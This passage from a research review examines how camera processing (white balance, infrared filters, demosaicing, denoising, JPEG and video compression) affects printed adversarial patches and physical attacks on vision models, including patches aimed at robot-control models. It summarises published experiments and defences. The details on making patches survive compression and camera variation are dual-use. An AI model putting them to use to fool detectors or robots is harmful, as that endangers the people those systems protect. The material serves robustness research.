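Automatic white balance, like automatic exposure, depends on the scene. The "grey world" method scales the red, green and blue channels until the picture's average colour is grey. Suppose a scene averages 0.3 in each channel, and a red patch with values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 covers a fifth of it. The averages become 0.38, 0.26 and 0.26, so the method multiplies red by 0.26/0.38, or 0.68. The patch's red value drops from 0.7 to 0.48, and the person holding it takes on a blue-green tint.

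Real cameras often use more elaborate methods, but these can fail in similar ways. *Deep Camera* (2019) found that many of the standard white-balance algorithms it tested do poorly when one colour dominates the scene and better when the scene contains white objects. A white wall behind the person may therefore change how the camera records the patch.

None of the physical attack studies discussed here varies white balance alone. Afifi and Brown (2019) found in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* that wrong white-balance settings reduced the accuracy of two image classifiers by about 6% on images without an attack. Afifi (2021) reports in *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* that such errors also harm segmentation, which labels every pixel. So wrong white balance can cause more errors in a patch test even if it does not affect the patch.

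Schack and colleagues lit a scene with an RGB lamp and varied the lamp's hue. Their scene-wide patch failed at hues between roughly 200 and 300 degrees, from blue to magenta, while the detector handled the unpatched scene equally well at every hue. They also trained a small network to find the software settings for brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that best imitated the lamp. In one example, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the imitation, so the patch looked much stronger in software than it was under the real lamp.

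A coloured lamp changes *L* before the light reaches the sensor, and a colour adjustment in software cannot fully reproduce this change. Under a nearly pure blue lamp, red and yellow inks both turn almost black, whereas a software hue shift keeps them distinguishable. Schack and colleagues do not say how they set the webcam's white balance, which may have added to the effect.

Kühr and colleagues found that a colour shift can change which wrong label a classifier gives without stopping the attack. The stop sign's red looked different in their photographs than in their simulation, partly because of white balance, and the classifiers often gave different wrong labels from those in the simulation. With the LEDs off, both classifiers recognised the sign in every photograph, so the colour shift alone did not cause the errors. In a version of the fan that used visible light, colour determined whether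 the attack worked. Blue, cyan and magenta discs in front of a stop sign succeeded in every frame at all four distances, but a red disc failed in every frame at 5 m.

### Printer error and camera error

A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. The non-printability score is a penalty that steers the optimiser towards colours it can reproduce:

$$L_{NPS} = \sum_{p}\min_{q\in Q}\lVert p-q\rVert$$

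Here *p* runs over the colours of the patch's pixels, and *Q* is a list of printable colours. The score is zero if every pixel has a colour from the list. Thys and colleagues used this kind of term for printable colours.

The non-printability score covers only the colour changes between file and paper. When the patch is photographed, the lamp, the sensor's filters, white balance and the tone curve change the colours again, so two cameras can record it differently even if it has a perfect score and prints exactly as designed. Attackers sometimes build the score's list of printable colours by photographing a printed palette, which mixes that camera's own colour changes into the list. Even then, the score only steers the optimiser away from colours that are not on the list, and does not predict how another camera will record the rest.

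*TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, corrects the printer's and camera's colour errors together. The attackers print a board of reference colours, photograph it, and train a small neural network to map the original colours to the photographed ones. During optimisation, every version of the patch passes through this network before it enters the simulated scene. This makes the simulated patch look more like a real photograph, but the network is fitted to one combination of printer, camera and lighting. If the patch fails on another camera, the attackers cannot tell from the mapping how much of the original error came from the printer. They could find out by photographing the same printed board with both cameras, because any difference between the two sets of colours must then come from the cameras.

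### Local tone mapping and HDR

A single tone curve gives equal input values the same output anywhere in the picture. Local tone mapping brightens dark regions and darkens bright ones before that curve is applied. If it doubles the values in a shaded region and halves them in a sunlit one, the dark squares from the earlier example come out at 81 and 111 and the light squares at 148 and 177. The same patch therefore has different contrast in front of a dark hedge than in front of a bright wall. At the patch's border, the camera averages the patch with its background, which can leave a halo.

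Local tone mapping cannot restore what the sensor has clipped, but temporal HDR can avoid the clipping. The camera takes several exposures in quick succession, divides each by its exposure time, and averages them:

$$\hat{x}(p) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(p)\,x_i(p)/t_i}{\sum_i w_i(p)}$$

The weight *w_i* is close to zero where exposure *i* is clipped or very dark. In the clipping example, the light squares would have needed values of 1.2 and 1.8. An exposure an eighth as long records 0.15 and 0.225, and multiplying these by eight recovers the original values. The tone curve then has to compress the wider range into 255 levels.

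The exposures happen at different times, so a moving patch is in a different place in each. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.4 cm in a hundredth of a second, which is 21 pixels at a distance of 2 m for a phone with a focal length of 3000 pixels. If the light squares come from the short exposure and the dark ones from the long exposure, the edges between them double or shift. Some cameras detect the movement and use only one exposure in that area, which brings back the clipping or the noise.

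Flicker causes a similar problem. Many LED lamps flicker 100 times a second. An 8-millisecond exposure averages most of a flicker cycle, but a 1-millisecond exposure may capture only the bright or dark part. The light areas of the patch then vary in brightness from frame to frame while the dark areas stay steady. A patch on a flickering display can lose part of its pattern in the short exposure, and an attacker can also time pulses of light to coincide with one of the exposures. HDR sensors with several light-sensitive elements per pixel can record the exposures at the same time, which avoids most of these problems.

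In their review of vehicle-camera security, Kühr and colleagues compared HDR on and off in one scene. They placed a stop sign 10 m from the camera and shone a laser rangefinder into the lens from just below the sign. The detector missed the sign without HDR but found it with HDR, with a score of 0.99, almost the same as without the laser. The laser also made the detector mistake a building for a train, and HDR lowered the score for that false detection only from 0.99 to 0.97. Because this was a blinding attack, it is weak evidence about printed patches, which depend on a pattern rather than on overwhelming the sensor.

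### Infrared-cut filters

Silicon sensors respond to near-infrared light (roughly 780 to 1000 nanometres), which people cannot see. Many cameras block it with an infrared-cut filter. Some vehicle and surveillance cameras have no such filter, so that they work better at night.

An infrared-blocking filter can determine whether an infrared pattern works. In the fan study, Kühr and colleagues tested the same model of Sony sensor with and without the filter, keeping the processing the same. Both classifiers misread the sign in every image taken without the filter. When the filter was present, the fan's pattern disappeared and both classifiers identified the sign correctly in every image, with an average confidence of about 93%. The filter therefore accounts for the whole difference. Someone who tested this attack only on a camera with a filter would conclude that it does not work.

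The filter also affects ordinary prints. The red, green and blue filters on a sensor let some infrared through, so infrared sunlight reflected from the ink can raise the values in all three channels. If a red square has values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, adding 0.3 to each gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which is a paler red.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) warns that using the filter as a defence would significantly impair cameras at night and in low light. The paper's alternative, an infrared-absorbing film on the sign, made the sign much harder to recognise in natural light. Kühr and colleagues also tried detecting the attack in software. Their sensor records the infrared light as a white area with a magenta fringe. A program that looks for this fringe caught between 55% and 99% of the attacked images, depending on the test, and raised only two false alarms in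 about 27,000 harmless images. The fringe's colour depends on the sensor, so another camera would need its own version of the program.

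## Demosaicing, denoising and compression: whether fine patterns survive

Demosaicing, denoising, sharpening and compression change broad areas of colour very little, but they may remove detail a few pixels wide, increase its contrast, or turn it into a pattern that was not in the scene.

### Sampling through the colour mosaic

In the Bayer pattern, a quarter of the pixels record red, a quarter record blue and half record green. Red and blue pixels occur only in every second row and every second column, so those two channels need at least four pixels for each pair of light and dark stripes. Green pixels occur in every row and column, so the green channel can record horizontal or vertical stripes about twice as fine.

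The simplest demosaicing method is bilinear interpolation, which averages the nearest pixels that measured the missing colour. This works well where the colour changes slowly, but it can erase fine patterns and replace them with false colours. For example, the image of a black and white checkerboard may fall on the sensor with squares exactly one pixel wide. If the white squares cover the red and blue sites and the black squares cover the green ones, interpolation produces a uniform magenta. If the checkerboard moves by one pixel, the result is a uniform green.

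Vertical stripes one pixel wide partly survive. The green channel keeps about half of their contrast, but red is at its maximum everywhere and blue is at zero, or the reverse, so the picture shows faint stripes on an orange or blue background.

Real stripes rarely match the pixel grid so exactly. If each light-dark pair is 2.1 pixels wide instead of 2, the stripes drift in and out of step with the mosaic, and the picture shows coloured moiré, orange and blue bands that repeat every 42 pixels. When software shrinks the picture from 4000 pixels to 640, the stripes blur together but the bands remain, repeating every 7 pixels or so. An error made at the scale of single sensor pixels can therefore still reach a detector that works on small pictures.

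More elaborate demosaicing methods reduce these errors by interpolating along edges instead of across them and by using the green channel to help estimate red and blue. Two cameras with the same sensor can therefore produce different false colours from the same fine printed pattern if they demosaic differently.

### Moiré as an attack

Screens are a common source of moiré because their red, green and blue subpixels form a regular grid that interferes with the grid of pixels on the camera's sensor. In *Moiré Attack (MA)*, Niu, Guo and Wang (2021) photographed images on four kinds of display with a Google Pixel 4, a Huawei phone and a Sony camera, at angles from 30 to 145 degrees. Some but not all of the photographs fooled an image classifier. The paper gives no error rates by camera or display, so the experiment shows only that moiré can cause errors.

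Their main attack simulates a camera photographing a screen. The simulation enlarges an image to the size of the monitor, replaces each pixel with a 3 × 3 block of subpixels, rotates the result, adds lens distortion and samples it through a Bayer mosaic. The attacker then adds a small pattern in place of sensor noise. The simulation demosaics and denoises the image, and the attacker uses gradients to find the pattern that best misleads the classifier. With changes of at most 4 grey levels out of 255, the attack made the classifier mislabel 100% of the test images, and produced a wrong label chosen by the attacker on 97%.

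The moiré attack by Niu and colleagues also withstood JPEG compression unusually well. At quality 20, it still succeeded 93.8% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a conventional iterative attack. Most of this gain seems to come from the moiré itself. Niu and colleagues stress that their noise enters before demosaicing, but when they added it afterwards, the attack still succeeded 85.7% of the time at the same quality.

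The simulated moiré may fool the classifier without any optimised noise. That would also explain why the attack succeeds against five other classifiers 93% to 98% of the time, compared with 17% to 23% for the conventional attack. Niu and colleagues tested rotation and dimming without noise (16.3% errors), but not moiré without noise. Four networks designed to remove moiré never lowered the success rate below 97.4%, which is evidence against this explanation, although they left some of the pattern in place.

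An attacker who owns only the screen does not control the noise in someone else's camera sensor. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it hard to get a model to give a chosen wrong answer in practice.

### Denoising and sharpening

A plain blur removes noise and detail alike. Denoisers try to separate the two, often by size. The bilateral filter, for example, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, where the weight of neighbour *q* for pixel *p* is

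$$w(p,q)=\exp\left(-\frac{|p-q|^2}{2\sigma_d^2}-\frac{(r(p)-r(q))^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right)$$

Here *r* is the pixel value, σ*_d* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and σ*_r* sets how quickly it falls with difference in value. If σ*_r* is 10 grey levels, a neighbour that differs by 4 levels keeps 92% of its weight, and one that differs by 60 keeps almost none. A perturbation of plus or minus 2 levels therefore averages out, while the border between two patch squares that differ by 60 levels stays sharp.

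*Fragile by Design* (2025) lists this filter among the traditional ways to clean up attacked images, because it smooths fine adversarial noise while preserving important structures. The filter also preserves a high-contrast patch, since it treats the patch as one of those structures.

Many cameras do some of their denoising on the RAW image. According to *Toward Efficient Deep Blind RAW Image Restoration* (2024), RAW values are proportional to the light in the scene and typically have 12 to 14 bits, compared with 8 bits in the finished picture, which makes noise easier to model. Cameras also tend to denoise more at high gain, so a faint texture that survives in daylight may vanish indoors. Video cameras often average successive frames, which can smear a moving patch but makes a stationary one clearer by reducing the noise around its pattern.

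Sharpening works in the opposite direction. A common method subtracts a blurred copy *b* from the image *r* and adds some of the difference back:

$$s = r + a\,(r-b)$$

If pixel values jump from 100 to 160 at an edge, sharpening with *a* = 0.5 and a three-pixel average as the blur changes the pixels on either side to 90 and 170, so the local difference grows from 60 to 80. For stripes, the filter multiplies the contrast by 1 + *a*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the fraction of contrast that the blur would leave, so fine stripes gain the most. Sharpening can't restore detail that the lens or the denoiser has completely removed, because there is no contrast left to multiply.

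### What JPEG rounds away

JPEG first separates each pixel's brightness, 0.299*R* + 0.587*G* + 0.114*B*, from two colour-difference values. In the common 4:2:0 setting, it then applies chroma subsampling, which averages the colour differences over blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and keeps brightness at full resolution. A checkerboard of single red pixels (200, 50, 50) and green pixels (50, 126, 50) has almost constant brightness, so it can come out as a uniform brown (125, 88, 50). A black and white checkerboard passes through this step unchanged.

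Next, the encoder divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and describes every block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine. The amount of each pattern is

$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where *f* is the pixel value minus 128, *u* and *v* run from 0 to 7, and *C* is 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 otherwise. The encoder divides each *F*(*u*, *v*) by a step size from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies by the step again. This rounding, called quantisation, is where most of the loss occurs.

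Suppose an attacker adds one of these wave patterns with an amplitude of *A* grey levels. If *u* and *v* are both at least 1, the squared cosines add up to 4 in each direction, so the pattern adds ¼ × 4 × 4 × *A* = 4*A* to its own component and nothing to the others. In the standard brightness table for quality 50, the step is 99 for the finest component (7, 7) and 12 for the coarse component (1, 1). In an otherwise flat block, JPEG therefore rounds the fine pattern to zero if its amplitude is below about 12 (4*A* < 49.5), but the coarse pattern only if its amplitude is below 1.5 (4*A* < 6).

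| Amplitude before JPEG | Finest component, after | Coarse component, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 13 | 25 | 12 |
| 40 | 50 | 39 |

A fine pattern that only just clears the threshold comes out of JPEG compression nearly twice as strong. The photograph's own content can also push a weak pattern over the threshold. For example, JPEG would round a value of 45 in a block's finest component to zero. Adding a pattern with an amplitude of 2 raises that value to 53, which JPEG rounds up to a full step of 99, so the decoded picture contains a fine pattern with an amplitude of 25.

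In widely used JPEG software, quality 75 roughly halves the steps used at quality 50, and quality 20 multiplies them by 2.5. The threshold for the finest pattern is then about 6 grey levels at quality 75 and 31 at quality 20. At quality 50, the colour-difference table has its largest step, 99, for 51 of the 64 components. After subsampling, each colour-difference block also covers 16 × 16 pixels of the picture. A patch that depends on fine colour contrast is therefore more vulnerable to JPEG compression than one that depends on brightness.

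Giving up colour makes an attack harder, though. *DRIFT* (2026), an attack on models that control robot arms, worked with a greyscale patch only when the patch was allowed to differ from its starting image about twice as much as a colour patch.

The effect of compression also depends on whether the picture is compressed before or after it is shrunk. If a phone saves a picture 4000 pixels wide as a JPEG and software then shrinks it to 640, each 8 × 8 block ends up just over a pixel wide, so shrinking would have removed the finest components even without compression. A surveillance camera may shrink the picture to 640 pixels first and then compress it. The patch that spanned 14 pixels in the earlier phone example then covers less than two blocks in each direction, and the rounding removes detail that the detector would otherwise have received.

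### How video coding differs

Video codecs such as H.264 and H.265 also use block transforms and quantisation, but they apply them to the difference between a block and a prediction of it made from neighbouring blocks or another frame. For a stationary patch, the encoder may send one detailed frame and then almost nothing, so detail missing from the first frame can stay missing until the encoder sends a correction. For a moving patch, the encoder copies the block from its previous position, often interpolating between pixels, which blurs it slightly. Consecutive frames are therefore not independent tests of a patch.

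By default, H.264 uses the same quantisation step for every frequency component of a block, whereas JPEG uses a table that usually sets larger steps for fine detail. The H.264 step size doubles each time the quantisation setting rises by 6. The codec's deblocking filter then smooths small jumps at block borders, and may also smooth a faint edge of the patch that lies there.

The operator usually sets a bit rate, and the encoder chooses the quantisation to meet it. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), which studies hidden marks that, like adversarial patterns, must survive compression, points out that the same nominal quality setting degrades some images more than others.

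Adversarial noise also takes extra bits to encode. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (2024) found that attacked images compress to larger files even when the attack was not meant to enlarge them. *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (2024) found that the newer codec H.266 smoothed the noise of a simple attack but used more bits to encode the image. At a fixed bit rate, an encoder would have to compensate with coarser quantization, so a finely detailed patch might be recorded less accurately. Both papers tested digital perturbations of still images, not filmed patches.

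Strong compression does not reliably remove an attack. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020) altered fake videos so that detectors would accept them as real, then compressed them with H.264 at a quantisation setting of 40. The quantisation steps at 40 are about seven times as large as at 23, the usual high-quality setting in that research. The attack still succeeded 80.39% of the time against one detector and 90.50% against another.

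### The first photographs of adversarial images

Before 2016, researchers had fed adversarial images to classifiers as files, and it was unclear whether the small changes in these images could survive being photographed. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed clean and attacked images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5X phone. They used QR codes in the corners to crop and straighten each photo automatically. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light and did not adapt the attacks to the camera.

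They compared three ways to compute the perturbation, each of which changes pixel values by at most ε out of 255. The "fast" method computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction makes the correct class less likely. The basic iterative method takes many small steps instead. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

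To measure what the camera does to an attack, they defined the destruction rate:

$$d=\frac{\text{attacks that worked as files and fail as photographs}}{\text{attacks that worked as files}}$$

An attack "worked" if the classifier recognised the clean file and misread the attacked one. It fails as a photograph if the classifier gives the right answer again. These are the rates for randomly chosen images, counting only the classifier's first answer:

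| ε | Fast | Basic iterative | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Kurakin and colleagues found that the attack that worked best on digital files worked worst after the images were printed and photographed. At ε = 16, the iterative least-likely-class method cut the classifier's accuracy to 1.0% on files, but accuracy was 60.0% on photographs. With the fast method, accuracy was 36.3% on files and 36.4% on photographs. They attribute the difference to the subtler patterns that iterative methods produce, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

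They then repeated the test with 102 images per setting for which the attacked file had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence. For the iterative methods, the destruction rate mostly went up, even though an attacker would naturally pick such images. At ε = 16, it rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. High confidence on a file did not reliably predict survival, probably because the attack was tuned to exact pixel values.

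The destruction rate can overstate how many attacks survive, because it ignores whether the classifier recognises the photograph of the clean print. In the preselected set, with the least-likely-class method at ε = 2, the classifier recognised 93.1% of the photographs of attacked prints and 92.2% of the photographs of clean prints, so the attack had no measurable effect left. The destruction rate was also 93.1%, which suggests that about 7% of the attacks survived, but printing and photography cause about as many errors without an attack.

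Kurakin and colleagues used only one printer and one phone, so they could not tell which part of the process weakened the attacks. To investigate, they applied one change at a time to the image files at ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods.

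### JPEG as a defence

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) fixed the JPEG quality at 75 and varied the strength of the fast gradient sign method. On clean images, the classifier's top label had an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of 1 grey level cut that label's probability to below 0.15, and JPEG compression raised it back to just over 0.4. At 5 and 10 grey levels, compression made hardly any difference.

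The rounding example helps to explain the gap. A perturbation that randomly raises or lowers every pixel by 1 grey level adds about 1 to each of the 64 components, while even the smallest brightness step at quality 75 is 5. A change of 10 grey levels adds about 10, which is more than half a step in all the coarse components. This is only a rough guide because adversarial patterns are not random.

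Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any change of the same size would help as JPEG did. They shuffled the changes that JPEG had made to each image among the pixels and added them to the attacked image. The probability of the original answer fell slightly further, so JPEG does more than add noise. They had supposed that compression moves an image back towards ordinary photographs, but wrote that they did not yet understand the effect.

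JPEG compression soon failed as a defence against attackers who expected it. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) describes how Shin and Song replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation, so that gradients could pass through the compressor and be used to find patterns that survive it.

Attacks that are not designed to survive compression still often fail. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), only 15.33% of images from one version of the Square Attack, and very few from another method, SimBA, kept practically all their effect after JPEG compression. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' accuracy under attack, but that the harm from stronger compression eventually outweighed the benefit.

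### Testing the claim that the ISP protects

If processing removes fine patterns, sending a suspicious image through a camera's ISP should clean it. Zhang and colleagues built a defence on this idea. A neural network first estimates the RAW image behind the attacked RGB picture. Two ISPs, one a neural network and the other a conventional chain of software steps, then turn that estimate back into RGB, and the defence mixes the two results 70 to 30. The team trained the networks on 20,000 pairs of RAW and finished images from a Huawei phone and a Canon camera, none of them attacked.

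They tested it on ImageNet photographs against projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong iterative attack, limited to changes of 4 grey levels out of 255. The classifier was right 66.17% of the time with this defence, 21.74% with JPEG compression, and 50.05% with the best of the other defences they tested against that attack.

To test whether RAW mattered, Zhang and colleagues stopped the conversion at later stages of the pipeline. Accuracy under the same attack was 59.83% after demosaicing, 55.41% after colour balance, 54.02% after white balance, and 50.91% after the final tone adjustment. It also fell to 47.29% when they trained on artificial RAW images made from ordinary pictures. They conclude that real sensor data contains statistical information that helps expose an attack.

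The choice of ISP hardly mattered in Zhang and colleagues' test against the fast method: the conventional ISP alone gave 64.25%, the learned one alone 65.39%, and the mixture 66.02%. Most of the benefit must therefore come from the network that estimates the RAW image, rather than from the ISP. That network was trained partly on pictures with added noise to produce the clean RAW image, so it is a denoiser as well as a converter. Ordinary cameras don't contain such a network.

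An attacker can also plan for this defence by using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation for any step without gradients when calculating how to change the image. Under BPDA, the defended classifier was wrong more often than right, with an accuracy of 38.85%, but none of the six rival defences in the same test exceeded 6.39%. Zhang and colleagues slightly modified their defence for this test, so the 38.85% figure does not describe exactly the same system.

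Converting an image to RAW and back can also help an attacker. In *ISPCloak*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) convert AI-generated images to RAW, add realistic sensor noise and process them again. They report that the resulting images mislead many detectors of AI-generated images.

### Why a printed patch may behave differently

In most of these tests, the perturbations changed pixels by at most a few grey levels and were added after the camera had processed the image. A printed patch reaches the sensor as light, just as a poster does, so its RAW image has real photon noise and lens blur. A defence that looks for departures from natural sensor data therefore has much less to detect.

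Printed patches are also much stronger. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* notes that patch attacks limit the area they cover but put little or no limit on the change in colour. *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which introduced the printed patch for classifiers, aimed for a pattern that would be extremely conspicuous to the network. Two squares 60 grey levels apart have an amplitude of 30, well above JPEG's threshold of 12 for even the finest component at quality 50.

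Newer methods of cleaning images may have the same weakness. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) removes pixel-level detail while keeping the shapes of objects, then uses a generative model to restore sharpness. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) keeps the broad structure of the image. Both choices make sense against faint noise, but a patch with large, coarse shapes would presumably survive. *NAPPure* (2025) found a related weakness in standard methods, which often fail to undo attacks that distort or blur an image instead of adding noise to it.

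Even a high-contrast patch can fail after compression. The patch in *DRIFT* can contain any colours, but it covers only 32 × 32 pixels, or 4 × 4 JPEG blocks, of a 224 × 224 picture from a simulated robot's wrist camera. Without compression, it made almost every task fail. With JPEG compression at quality 75 and above, it spoiled 75% to 100% of otherwise successful tasks in two of the four task groups and 38% to 94% in a third. At quality 50 and below, it spoiled at most 12% in all three. In the fourth group, which has longer tasks, it still spoiled 16% to 21% at the strongest compression.

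That patch probably depended on fine detail. The attackers pasted it at the same place and size in every picture, so the optimisation did not discourage patterns that a camera would lose. Random rescaling and total variation loss, both commonly used for printed patches, favour coarser patterns. The test was also severe because it compressed the small picture that the model received.

Suppressing fine detail for too much of training can weaken a patch. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) produced a stronger patch when it controlled the patch's frequencies for only the first seven passes through the data than when it did so throughout training. The paper also tested JPEG compression, but it compressed the patch file before inserting it into the pictures. A camera compresses the patch together with its surroundings, after the lens and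 resizing have changed it.

An attacker who expects compression can recover some of the attack's lost effectiveness while keeping some fine detail. In *DRIFT*, including JPEG compression in the optimisation raised the share of tasks spoiled at quality 50 from 2% to 28.7%, but the attackers knew the exact quality setting. Someone printing a patch for an unknown camera would have to guess that setting, the demosaicing, the denoising and the size at which the camera compresses its pictures.

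## The same attack photographed with different cameras

A model can produce different outputs for the same object when two phones photograph it, even without an attack. Anyone who compares an attack across cameras needs to know how large this baseline difference is.

### Five phones and no attack

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The phones were a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and one model each from LG, HTC and Motorola. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app on each phone timed the shots so that every phone photographed the same pictures. The researchers took 68,125 photos from five angles and ran the image classifier MobileNetV2 on all of them.

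The classifier's accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone. But for 14% to 17% of the images, it was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this share the instability. They leave out images that the classifier got wrong on every phone, because it is hard to say which of two wrong answers is worse. Accuracy doesn't show this disagreement, because two phones that each lead to 40 errors in 100 images have the same accuracy even if the errors fall on different images.

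An image classifier labeled one photo of a water bottle "bubble" and another "water bottle", although the same Galaxy S10 took both about a second apart and nobody touched the phone in between. Such conflicts were much less common within one phone model than between models, but they mean that if a label changes after someone adds a patch, the patch may not be the reason. Several photos taken with each camera before adding the patch would show how often the label changes anyway.

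Most of the unstable images were borderline cases, in which the classifier's confidence was low and about the same for right and wrong answers. For a smaller group, its confidence was very high on one phone and low on another.

### What makes the phones disagree

Cidon and colleagues then varied one step at a time. To test ISPs and compression, they used a computer to process RAW photos from the iPhone and the Samsung. They couldn't access the full ISP on any phone, so they used two photo programs, ImageMagick and Photoshop, in place of two ISPs. To test the phones' processors and operating systems, they had five other phones classify identical image files.

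| What differed | Versions compared | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phone | 5 phones | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| ISP software | ImageMagick, Photoshop | 54.8%, 50.0% | 14.1% |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| JPEG quality | 100, 85, 50 | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 other phones | not given | 0.6% |

Of the steps tested separately, the ISP software made the largest difference, even though that test compared only two versions. Adding versions to a comparison can only raise instability, because each one is another chance for an answer to differ. If the figures all refer to the same photos, the classifier was right about 9.5% of them only with ImageMagick and 4.7% only with Photoshop. Switching from ImageMagick to Photoshop therefore corrected some errors, although it made the classifier less accurate overall. The small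 effect in the last row seems to come from how the phones decode JPEG files, because it disappeared when Cidon and colleagues used PNG files.

These percentages are not shares of the phones' disagreement, because a borderline image can change its label for many reasons and so may appear in several rows. A further test by Cidon and colleagues supports this reading. They had the iPhone and the Samsung save RAW images and converted both sets with the same program. If ISPs and compression caused most of the disagreement, this should have removed most of it, but instability fell by only 11.5% on average. The researchers suggest that the phones had already partly processed the "RAW" files. The lenses and sensors also differed, and photographing a screen can add moiré that varies from camera to camera.

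Retraining the classifier helped more. Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned it on the Samsung photos, with a penalty whenever its internal representations of the Samsung and iPhone photos of the same picture differed. This reduced instability between the two phones to 3.9%, compared with 7.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Using ten iPhone photos per class worked nearly as well (4.2%). Training with random changes to hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality, which requires no second phone, reached 4.5% with a different penalty. The paper's headline reduction of about 75% seems to include the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning, since the penalty alone cut instability by a little under half. Accepting the right answer anywhere in the classifier's top three improved both accuracy and instability by about 30%.

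### Six cameras and three patches

Wei, Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of printed patches on different cameras. They photographed six patches with a Sony α7R IV, a Canon camera and four phones (an iPhone 15, a Redmi K20, a Huawei P50 and a Samsung S22). In each picture, one person carried a patch and another carried none, as a control. The researchers took five photos per camera and patch in each of four sessions, which gave 20 photos of each patch per camera and 720 in all.

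Three of the patches Wei and colleagues tested were not their own designs: random noise, AdvPatch by Thys and colleagues, and T-SEA, the later patch that did so well on average precision in the digital test. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each. Wei and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so the intervals for AdvPatch come from applying the exact binomial method to their counts.

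| Camera | Random noise | AdvPatch | 95% interval for AdvPatch | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 0% | 20% | 6–44% | 0% |
| Canon | 0% | 35% | 15–59% | 0% |
| iPhone | 0% | 0% | 0–17% | 5% |
| Redmi | 0% | 10% | 1–32% | 0% |
| Huawei | 0% | 20% | 6–44% | 0% |
| Samsung | 0% | 20% | 6–44% | 0% |

In the random noise control, the detector found the person in all 120 photos, so neither the cameras nor a colourful square on the body was enough to hide anyone. When AdvPatch hid someone, the pattern itself very probably mattered. This baseline is much steadier than the one in the phone test by Cidon and colleagues, probably because a person standing in plain view is easy to detect.

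Wei and colleagues attribute T-SEA's failure to the same extra boxes that lowered average precision in the digital test. In the physical test, an attack counted as a failure if the detector drew any box on the person, even one around only half the body.

That can't be the whole explanation, because T-SEA also had a digital ASR of 44.5%, more than twice AdvPatch's 19.7%, and spurious boxes don't affect ASR. Differences in scoring may account for some of the gap. Standard digital scoring requires a box to overlap the labelled one by at least half, so a box around half of a person may count as a miss, but it counts as a detection in the physical test. Printing, distance and lighting may also have weakened T-SEA more than AdvPatch. The experiment does not separate these causes.

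### How much twenty photos can show

AdvPatch's success rate ranged from 0% on the iPhone (0 of 20 trials) to 35% on the Canon (7 of 20). This suggests that the camera matters, but with so few trials the evidence is weaker than the percentages imply. If AdvPatch's true success rate on the iPhone were 17%, it would still have a 2.4% chance of failing 20 times in a row, which is why the iPhone's confidence interval extends to about 17%. The intervals for the two cameras overlap slightly.

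Those two cameras had the highest and lowest success counts of the six, so some gap between them is expected even if the patch worked equally well on every camera. If they were the only two tested, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.8% of the time. A chi-squared test on all six cameras is fairer. AdvPatch succeeded in 21 of 120 photos, an average of 3.5 per camera, and the test gives 9.5 with five degrees of freedom. Differences of this size would arise about 9% of the time even if the camera made no difference.

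The photos are also not fully independent. If the five photos from a session tend to succeed or fail together, 20 photos carry little more information than four, and the true intervals are wider. However, all the cameras recorded the same scenes, so comparing them session by session could be more sensitive than comparing totals, but this would require the results for each photo.

Small samples are common in this field. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports success rates from 20 trials each, so their intervals are similarly wide.

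T-SEA's results are consistent across cameras only because the patch almost always failed, succeeding in 1 photo out of 120. A camera could hardly lower that rate, so these results can't be used to tell whether T-SEA depends on the camera. The low rates for both older patches are also not evidence that cameras weakened them. Over all six cameras, AdvPatch succeeded 17.5% of the time, close to its digital rate of 19.7%.

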